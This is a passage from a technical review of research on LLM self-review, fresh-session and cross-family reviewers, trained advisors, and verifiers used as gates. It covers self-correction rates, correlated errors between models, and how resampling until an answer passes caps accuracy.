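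Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often knew enough to correct themselves but did not try. The study's author, Ken Tsui, attributes this to the training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

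In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and every model recovered from some of them without being prompted to check. The errors still lowered success rates by an average of 61.6 points, excluding DeepSeek-R1, the only model with a small drop.

The 64.5% figure applies less directly to review stages than it seems to, because it measures whether a model interrupts its own reply. A review stage sends the draft back in a new prompt with a request to check it, which is closer to the user's-message condition. The test also used planted errors. When Tsui took errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest went uncorrected in either position, perhaps because the models lacked the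 knowledge to catch them. *Cross-Context Review* still cites the blind spot as a reason to review drafts in a fresh session.

A related worry is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own work over equally good work by others. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that models changed their own earlier answers less often than those of other models, and that this gap was larger than the one for people. The prompt attributed every earlier answer to another annotator, so the models were not told which answers were their own. A simpler explanation is that a model is more likely to accept an answer that it would also generate. The comparison doesn't isolate a bias, because there may also be good reason to change another model's answer.

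### Reasoning models that recheck their answers

Reasoning models review their work without a separate stage, often reaching an answer partway through their reasoning and then continuing to check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the reasoning line by line and listed every line that stated a possible final answer. A program then marked each candidate answer against the key. People checked 426 of the candidates and accepted 94%.

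Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a *reflection*. Over 90% of reflections were "confirmatory", meaning they kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

A good reviewer should confirm a right answer, but repeating a wrong one leaves the error in place. Comparing accuracy before and after reflection helps to separate these two cases. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages.

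| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net gain as share of wrong first answers | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
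| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |

Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time, and reflection raised its accuracy by 3.5 points. Reflection must therefore have corrected at least 19% of the wrong first answers, and more if it also made some right answers wrong. This is consistent with the 2% figure because the models rechecked more on easier problems, where fewer first answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B stated about seven candidate answers per problem on MATH-500, the easiest set, and fewer than four on AIME 2025, one of the hardest. Most reflections therefore followed an answer that was already right. If reflection rarely made right answers wrong, it still left at least four in five of the wrong first answers uncorrected.

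The gains are small enough that extraction errors could matter. If gpt-oss-120b copied a correct first answer in the wrong form, the program would have marked it wrong, and the next candidate would have looked like a correction. The method also doesn't count any checking before the first candidate, such as when a model catches a mistake halfway through its calculation.

Kang and colleagues then used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Adding a classifier that allowed more reflection on selected problems raised accuracy to 81.8% and reduced the saving to 24.5%. Compared with full reasoning, the share of wrong answers still rose by about a fifth, from 15.3% to 18.2%, though the paper presents the 2.9-point loss in accuracy as modest. On MATH-500, stopping at the first answer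 more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. A milder setting saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

Reflection seems to help models more as training data than when they use it while answering. Two models scored 4.05 points higher when trained on solutions with six candidate answers than when trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points.

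### Noticing errors without fixing them

A model that could tell its wrong answers from its right ones would gain from self-review if finding errors were the only obstacle. Tao and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered a question, then saw the question again with its answer and had to agree or disagree. In MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 questions, the model sees a mathematics problem with a possibly wrong answer and must pick which of four explanations matches that answer.

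On MalAlgoQA, the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. But their accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +0.5 points.

Both can be true because Claude's first answers were right 83% of the time, which left almost five right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix. In a multiple-choice test, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one helps only if the new choice is right. If a third of the changed wrong answers come out right, as expected from guessing among the other three options, a model with Claude's accuracy has to change wrong answers at about 15 times the rate it changes right ones to keep its score from falling.

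Tao and colleagues also removed the problem of detection by telling each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the right answer. This uses the answer key, so it is only a diagnosis. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-review. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, but fixed far fewer of the wrong ones:

| Model | Wrong answers fixed after being told |
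|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Guessing among the other three options | 33.3% |

Three of the five models did no better than guessing, and two did much worse. Tao and colleagues suggest that the weaker models were too confident in their first answer to change it. For those models, perfect error detection would mainly prevent them from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

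Self-review did more harm on a judgement task, in which the models read 908 film reviews and estimated each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. After self-review, the squared error of all five models rose by between 5% and 29%, while human annotators' error fell by 18%. The prompt was partly responsible, since asking a model whether it agrees may encourage it to disagree. When a neutral prompt asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the models made far fewer revisions and their squared error rose by less.

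The paper explains these results by arguing that self-review cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer because it adds no outside information. This argument is too broad, since the jacket problem already contains everything needed to reach $48, and a model that missed that answer once may find it with more calculation. The human annotators also improved when they revised their own answers without outside information. The experiments show only that these models rarely gained from a second look.

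*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that the strongest model, DeepSeek, fixed the smallest share of its errors, but this finding needs some caution. In a single review, DeepSeek fixed 5 of 30 errors and GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168. The 95% interval for GPT-3.5 (20% to 34%) lies within the one for DeepSeek (6% to 35%). The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but the study uses each model's best result across the rounds, and a developer without an answer key could not tell which result was best. The study also tested only wrong drafts, so GPT-3.5 might have fixed more errors but also changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

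### Refining eight answers before a vote

The strongest recent results in favour of self-review come from a method that doesn't rely on any single review being right. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight independent solutions to each problem. In each of four rounds, the model continued or rewrote each solution, criticised it and corrected it. The most common of the eight final answers was then used as the output.

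The baseline was a vote over eight solutions without refinement. The averages cover five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500.

| Model | Vote, average | Refined vote, average | Vote, MATH-500 | Refined vote, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 24.9 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 79.0 | 81.6 |

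To measure how much the critique contributed, the researchers had the model correct its solutions without one. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.6 without critiques and 58.0 with them, so about 26 of its 29 points of improvement came from rewriting alone. Some of those 26 points could be due to formatting, if the small model's first solutions often lacked an answer that the marking program could read. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 80.4 without critiques and 81.6 with them, so critiques supplied nearly half of a much smaller gain.

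The critiques raised the score in nine of the ten comparisons and never lowered it, which is encouraging. But a 1.2-point difference on MATH-500 amounts to six problems, and the larger differences on the other sets often come from one or two problems. The version with critiques also used more computation.

Individual corrections were much less reliable than the final vote. For some models and rounds, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The vote can still be right because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while right answers agree. In one published geometry example, five of the eight refined solutions ended at the right answer, 28°, and the others ended at 62°, 112° and 152°. The solution that ended at 112° had been right in earlier rounds, and the last critique missed the change.

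The same example includes a solution that the paper presents as the method's main kind of success. The answer was 28° both before and after the critique. In its critique, the model objected to the geometry and proposed the equation 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. It then ignored that equation and solved the problem another way. The critique's advice was wrong, though the request to rewrite may have helped.

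The main weakness of the comparison is that refinement used much more computation than the plain vote. Refinement takes 104 model calls per problem, and the vote takes eight. If generating eight solutions takes eight times as much computation as generating one, the paper's figures imply that refinement used between 6 and 34 times as much as the vote, depending on the model. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the vote an equal computation budget. They argue that extra solutions soon repeat themselves, and found that 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2024 fell into only about 2.5 groups of similar reasoning. A larger vote would plausibly have gained little, but they would have to run one to find out. Mirzaei did match the budgets, on models from the same family, and found no reliable advantage for self-review.

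### Where self-review helps

Self-review has worked best on tasks with many acceptable outputs, where the model can check its text against stated requirements or improve its style. In the rerun of constrained generation, stating the requirements clearly in the first prompt raised the score more than any review did, so it may be worth trying a better first prompt before adding a review. Most of the evidence for gains in style comes from preference scores, some of them assigned by models.

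A single round of self-review is a poor default for short questions with one right answer. It is most likely to do harm when the wrong options look plausible or the answer is a matter of judgement, and prompting the model to find problems increases that risk. Reasoning models already recheck their answers and gain a few points from doing so, which leaves less for a separate self-review to fix. With a separate self-review, DeepSeek-R1, one such model, gained 0.5 points on MalAlgoQA and lost 1.6 on a test of reasoning about time.

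Weaker models seem to get more from the critique itself. It helped Qwen2.5-1.5B more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in revisions of harmful replies. But Llama-2, the weakest model in Huang and colleagues' tests, lost the most from self-review on mathematics, so a high error rate alone doesn't justify the stage. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, the newest models in any of these self-review tests, followed the same pattern as the older ones.

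## Choosing a different reviewer or advisor

If a model's review of its own draft helps little, the developer can change the reviewer. The easiest change is to keep the same model but start a new session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation behind the draft. The developer can also use a model from another company, a cheaper model, or a stronger one. A new reviewer may find different errors without improving the final answer, and some studies measure only which errors the reviewer finds.

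### The same model in a fresh session

A model that reviews its draft in the same session also rereads the instructions and reasoning that led to it, which may make it defend the draft. *Cross-Context Review* tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with five planted errors in each, and reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. The table gives percentages. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

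| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first look | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, also sees the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second look | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session did better than a second look in the same session (p = 0.004), but not reliably better than a single look in that session (p = 0.26). The paper's first version reported an advantage over both because it tested only the first of the three runs. In that run the fresh session scored 37.2 and the single look 25.7, but in the second run the single look scored higher, 28.6 to 25.0.

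The corrected version leaves out the third run of the single look. In that run, 92% of the comments appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be genuine model output. The advantage over a single look is statistically significant only if that run is included.

The model also reviewed in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. The matching program compared its comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, so the fresh reviews may have lost some credit. The program also counted a comment as a false alarm if it identified a real flaw that nobody had planted.

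The experiment ended with lists of errors, and no model revised the drafts, so it supports a narrow recommendation to run any second review in a new session. A new session also takes little compute, because the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens instead of a conversation that often exceeds 50,000.

### A model from another company

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces to three models from two other companies. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, did not differ significantly in F1 from Claude in a fresh session, but the two caught partly different errors. Both caught 41% of the errors that at least one of them caught, compared with an overlap of 52% between two sets of reviews by the same model.

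One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7% (p = 0.006). However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The gain may therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also measured only whether reviewers detected the errors, not whether their reviews changed the final output.

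### Three reviewers for the same 100 drafts

Tanveer tested how critiques from different reviewers affected the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed the same 100 solutions: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

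| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Repair | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong draft, answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right draft, answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Self-review repaired nine answers and damaged three, for a net gain of 6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.15). The reviewer from another family repaired 12 and damaged none, for a gain of 12 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). But the 6-point difference between the two could also be chance (p = 0.24), so the study doesn't establish that a reviewer from a different family leads to better final answers than self-review.

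The difference in false rejections is much clearer. Gemini rejected 18 of its own 52 right answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected one. In one case, Gemini correctly answered 17 to a problem about circles through sets of points. As reviewer, it then cited a theorem about triangles to argue that the number must be smaller, and as solver it changed the answer to 7.

If the solver had changed its answer after all 18 false rejections, self-review would have repaired nine answers and damaged 18, and accuracy would have fallen to 43%. Tanveer concludes that self-review looked safe only because the solver tended to keep its answers. Tanveer also stresses that all three right answers the solver changed became wrong, but this was inevitable because each problem has only one right answer.

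Reluctance is also an incomplete explanation. The solver changed its answer after 32 of the 41 justified rejections but only 3 of the 18 false ones, so it separated good critiques from bad ones better than the reviewer separated right drafts from wrong ones. It may have done this without weighing the critiques, by solving each problem again. It would then tend to reach the same answer where it had been right and a different one where it had been wrong.

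Self-review repaired 19% of wrong drafts and damaged 6% of right ones. If those rates held, the same self-review would lower the accuracy of a solver that already got more than about 76% of the problems right. This threshold is very rough because the rates are based on nine repaired drafts and three damaged ones.

Tanveer argues that the reviewers that detect most are not the ones that help most, and describes detection and benefit as inversely ordered. The inverse order holds for gpt-oss-20b and Gemini, but not for Llama, which detected least and helped least. Precision distinguishes gpt-oss-20b from Gemini better than detection does, since 27 of gpt-oss-20b's 28 rejections were justified, compared with 41 of Gemini's 59.

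The study used one solver and one set of 100 problems with numerical answers. The reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have flagged steps whose justification had been truncated. The provider's usage limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these unreadable replies as approvals. Counting them this way lowers the number of errors the model appears to catch, and possibly its false rejections too.

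Tanveer also doesn't report some useful baselines, such as how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b solves alone. If it solves more than 64, a developer would do better to let it answer than to use it as a reviewer. Tanveer also didn't test having Gemini try again without a critique, or taking a vote over several answers, although the tokens added by gpt-oss-20b's review would have been enough for about four more answers per problem.

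The title attributes the results to the reviewer's capability, but gpt-oss-20b and Gemini also differ in family and training. The experiment shows that the choice of reviewer can matter a lot, but not which of these differences caused the results.

### Errors that different models share

The case for choosing a reviewer or advisor from another model family assumes that its models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

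| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a tempting wrong option is a problem for a reviewer whatever makes it tempting.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones will reduce errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to coincide.

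Shared errors also appear outside general knowledge tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models estimation questions and found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Removing questions with suspect answers changed the shared error very little, which suggests that mistakes in the answer key don't explain most of it.

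In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison somewhat favors the single model, because identifying the best one required the answer key. Still, on 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer, so the right answer was often outvoted.

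Shared errors weaken a second opinion. Suppose a solver and a reviewer each get 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong. The reviewer works out its own answer and objects whenever it differs from the solver's.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both get wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Of these, same wrong option | about 1 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer approves | about 1 | 6 |
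| Wrong drafts for which it has the right answer | 16 | 10 |
| Right drafts it rejects | 16 | 10 |
| Share of approved drafts that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows what happens if the two models both fail on the same 10 questions and, as on Helm, choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. The reviewer then approves six wrong drafts instead of one. On the other four, it objects but doesn't have the right answer either, which can lead to a miscorrection. But it makes fewer false rejections, because more of its mistakes are on questions the solver also got wrong.

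Agreement between the models is still informative here, since it reduces the chance of an error from 20% to 8%, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes further, warning that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness. That is too strong as a general rule, and the comparison behind it includes only 12 questions on which the models shared a wrong answer.

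All these figures come from models answering questions. A reviewer that reads a draft may do better, because it can check individual steps, or worse, because the draft may lead it to the same mistake. Researchers can measure this directly by having every model review every other model's wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) sets up such a test with six models and questions about medical images. The reviewers don't know which model wrote each answer, and the analysis separates a model's leniency towards its own errors from its general leniency. A developer can run a small version of this test by giving each candidate reviewer the same set of wrong drafts.

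### A weaker reviewer

Tanveer's weakest reviewer did no harm only because it approved 98 of the 100 drafts. It praised one solution for correctly identifying a region and calculating its area, although the final answer was 6 and the right one was 133. The system returned exactly the same answers as the solver alone but used twice as many tokens. With a longer prompt, the reviewer model returned mostly empty text, so its behaviour could differ in another setup. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash also did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

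A weak advisor does more damage if it always gives advice. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model as an advisor to GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone and 52.0% after revising with the small model's advice. The test had only 25 questions, so the drop is about three questions.

In a second experiment, an untrained advisor told a coding agent how to work more efficiently. The agent's average number of steps fell from 19.1 to 13.7, but the share of problems it solved also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. A developer who looked only at speed or cost would have counted this as an improvement.

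### Training a small advisor

Once trained, a small advisor can help even a much stronger decider. In Asawa and colleagues' method, the advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same task. The decider attempts the task with each, and a program or another model scores the results. Training then makes the advisor more likely to give the kinds of advice that led to better scores. The decider doesn't change, so it can be a commercial model whose internals the developer can't access.

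GPT-4.1 mini answered 52.0% of the tax questions correctly with the untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one, which is 12 points above its score without advice. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never trained with that model. That gain is 18.4 points, or between four and five of the 25 questions. The paper reports it as a 27.4% improvement, which is relative to the starting score of 67.2%.

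The abstract also reports that Gemini 3 Pro took 24.6% fewer steps on coding tasks. The averages in the paper, 31.7 steps without advice and 26.3 with it, give a reduction of only 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model used in training.

To help, a trained advisor needs to supply information that the decider lacks. When GPT-4o mini translated from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained advisor raised its score from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5 scored 46.2 alone and only 47.8 with an advisor. On MATH-500, a trained advisor produced no significant gain, and the researchers think the advisor had nothing new to add.

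*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained advisors on 320 tasks that require an agent to call software tools. The advisor could give advice or stay silent before each of the agent's responses. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over repeated runs.

| Advisor | Agent: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Agent: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
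| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Another copy of the agent's own model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on task scores | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The untrained small model slightly lowered both scores, but after training with AdviSD it beat every other advisor. A copy of the agent's own model also helped, particularly with Claude. Nearly all of Claude's 5.5-point gain came from tasks with missing information and, to a lesser extent, missing tools. The advice may have reminded the agent to notice when something was missing.

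AdviSD adds feedback on individual pieces of advice. After a failed task, another model suggests what the advisor should have said. Some suggestions are sensible but useless, such as detailed instructions for a flight search that the agent already does well. The method therefore learns mainly from points where the original advice seemed to affect the agent's response. The advisor model estimates this effect by calculating how likely the recorded response was with and without the advice. Learning from the same number of randomly chosen points gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so part of the gain came from how the points were chosen.

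That calculation is only the advisor's prediction of the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't directly measure uptake. Agrawal and colleagues also used advice from unrelated tasks to set the threshold for "seemed to affect", but they never sent that advice to the agent. Sending it would have provided a shuffled control.

An advisor can also learn from a record of the decider's past mistakes. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a model describe a financial research agent's failures, then grouped them into common problems with specific fixes. The agent then attempted each training question under several strategies, and a small advisor learned to recommend the one that had worked. If no strategy beat the agent's usual approach, the advisor learned not to intervene.

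On 220 research questions, the advice raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0% and cost more per question; the advised version was 37% cheaper. The 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much, but matching the high-effort setting at that lower price would be useful. Koyluoglu works for the company that makes the agent, so an independent test would help.

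In a simulated shop, the same method raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2% on 500 tasks. Part of the benefit came from advice that copied the required size and colour from the task and listed them as buttons to click. Such advice takes information the agent tends to overlook and puts it in a form the agent can use. All these training methods need scored tasks, which a developer may not have for open-ended work.

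### A stronger advisor on demand

Anthropic's advisor tool, released in April 2026, lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one while it works on a task. When the cheaper model calls the tool, the system sends the stronger model the whole conversation, including the results of earlier actions. The stronger model usually returns 400 to 700 tokens of advice, and the cheaper one continues. The advisor can't use tools, so it can't run the code or open a web page to check a claim.

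Anthropic published these results when it launched the tool, with Opus 4.6 as the advisor:

| Worker and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, coding problems in nine programming languages | 2.7 points higher than alone, at 11.9% lower cost |
| Haiku 4.5, questions that require web research | 41.2% instead of 19.7% |

In the coding comparison, Anthropic made two other changes when it added the advisor. It turned off the reasoning that Sonnet did before responding when it worked alone, and it added a special prompt. Some of the saving may come from the missing reasoning. The two changes together could have raised or lowered accuracy, since removing the reasoning probably hurt Sonnet while the prompt may have helped it.

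The Haiku comparison is cleaner because reasoning was off in both versions and neither used the special prompt. A gain of 21.5 points on 1,266 questions can't be chance. But Anthropic didn't report how often either model followed the advice or include a placebo, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from what the advisor wrote. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, states that the main model generally follows the advisor unless its own evidence contradicts the advice, but gives no rate.

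When the worker consults the advisor also matters. According to Anthropic, an early reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the worker normally first consulted the advisor at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor had less to read at that stage, and the early call could replace a better-timed one. A prompt that made Haiku consult the advisor before changing any file raised its coding results by about 7.5 points, but a similar prompt lowered its web research results by about 4 points.

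Anthropic requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the worker, and notes that the benefit shrinks as the worker's ability approaches the advisor's. A developer whose worker is already the strongest available model therefore has no stronger advisor to use. A small specialist model may still help if it has learned something about the task that the stronger model hasn't, as it did for GPT-5.2 on the tax questions.

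## Verifiers and trained critics

A *verifier* is a reviewer that mainly outputs a verdict or score on whether an answer is correct. It can be a model, a set of software tests, or a program that checks proofs. It can reject a correct answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a missed error). The harm from these mistakes depends on how the system uses the verdict.

### Advice, selection and gates

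A system can show the verifier's or critic's verdict as advice to whoever makes the final decision, use it to pick one of several finished answers, or use it to determine whether an answer is allowed through.

| Use | After a false rejection | After a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The decider may keep the right draft or spoil it | The wrong draft usually goes forward |
| Selection | Another answer wins, which does no harm if it is also right | The wrong answer competes with the right ones and may win |
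| Gate | The system has to try again or return nothing | The wrong answer goes forward with the verifier's approval |

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the pipeline withholds every answer the verifier rejects and the model gets no second attempt, the verifier blocks, on average, 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 3.5 of the 70 right ones. This is worth doing if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth (3.5/18) as much harm as a right answer does good.

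A real gate can block far more good work than that. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a coding agent's published attempts to fix 492 software faults. The agent fixed 32.5% of them in one attempt. The figure fell to 25.1% when a model also had to rate the fix as at least 50% likely to be correct, so the gate blocked almost a quarter of the correct fixes. This comparison counts both blocked and wrong fixes as failures, so it doesn't measure the benefit of stopping wrong ones.

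### The chance that a passed answer is right

As before, let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong. Let *t* be the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then:

share of passed answers that are right = (1 − *p*)·*t* / [(1 − *p*)·*t* + *p*·*f*]

In the example, 66.5 right answers and 12 wrong ones pass, so 84.7% of passed answers are right. If the same verifier checks a weaker model that gets only 20 of 100 answers right, it passes 19 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so only 37% of passed answers are right. The percentage falls because the weaker model produces many more wrong answers, even though the verifier passes the same fraction of them as before.

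The verifier's objections are also more reliable with the weaker model. Of its 49 objections to that model's answers, 48 (98%) concern wrong answers, compared with 18 of 21.5 (84%) for the stronger model. A verifier can therefore be a poor gate for a weak model but still give it useful advice, if the model can act on an objection.

Very few right answers may reach the verifier when the problems are hard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human experts then judged the results and counted 13 problems as resolved, eight of them because the literature already contained a solution. If 13 of 700 proposed solutions were right, a verifier that passed 95% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones would pass about 12 right and 14 wrong, so people would still have to check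 everything it passed.

### Resampling until something passes

If the gate blocks an answer, the system can generate another one and keep going until something passes. Iyengar gives the chance that this returns a right answer within *N* attempts:

chance of a right answer = (*a*/*s*)·(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* is the chance that a single attempt is right and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all. As *N* grows, the result approaches *a*/*s*, the share of passed answers that are right. If each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of being right, the verifier above gives *a* = 0.19 and *s* = 0.51.

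| Attempts allowed | At least one would be right | System returns a right answer | System returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 36% | 61% |
| 10 | 89% | 37% | 63% |

Ten attempts almost always include a right answer, but the system usually returns a wrong one because a wrong answer passed the verifier first. More attempts can't raise accuracy above 37%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system would do best to make no attempts.

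Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had models write many programs for each task in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple coding tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger test sets showed which programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. A minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

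The ceiling is lower on hard questions, since fewer attempts at them are right. An answer that passes only after many failures is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that passes immediately. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found that the share that was wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to pass. Model judges underestimated this share.

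Better models also make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their main result is about the share of *passed* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. The two results can both be true. For example, if the strong model writes 90% of its programs correctly, the weak one 10%, and the tests pass every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's passed programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. A developer who changes the model has to measure *f* again before relying on the formula.

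### More judges, or a score

Adding judge calls did not lower *f* on MATH-500 when Iyengar tested it using published verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Each call went to one of the judges at random, and the majority decided. Going from one call to nine raised the share of right answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%. Final accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly confirmed the mistake.

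On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judge calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers to choose from, and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra judges therefore help when most judges reject most wrong answers, which a developer can check on a small set of labelled examples.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer gave the opposite pattern. On MATH-500, selection by a combined score from many verifiers was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for pass-or-fail judges. On GPQA, selection by the combined score was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. This method depends entirely on the answers rated highest, and on some tasks a persuasive wrong answer gets the top rating.

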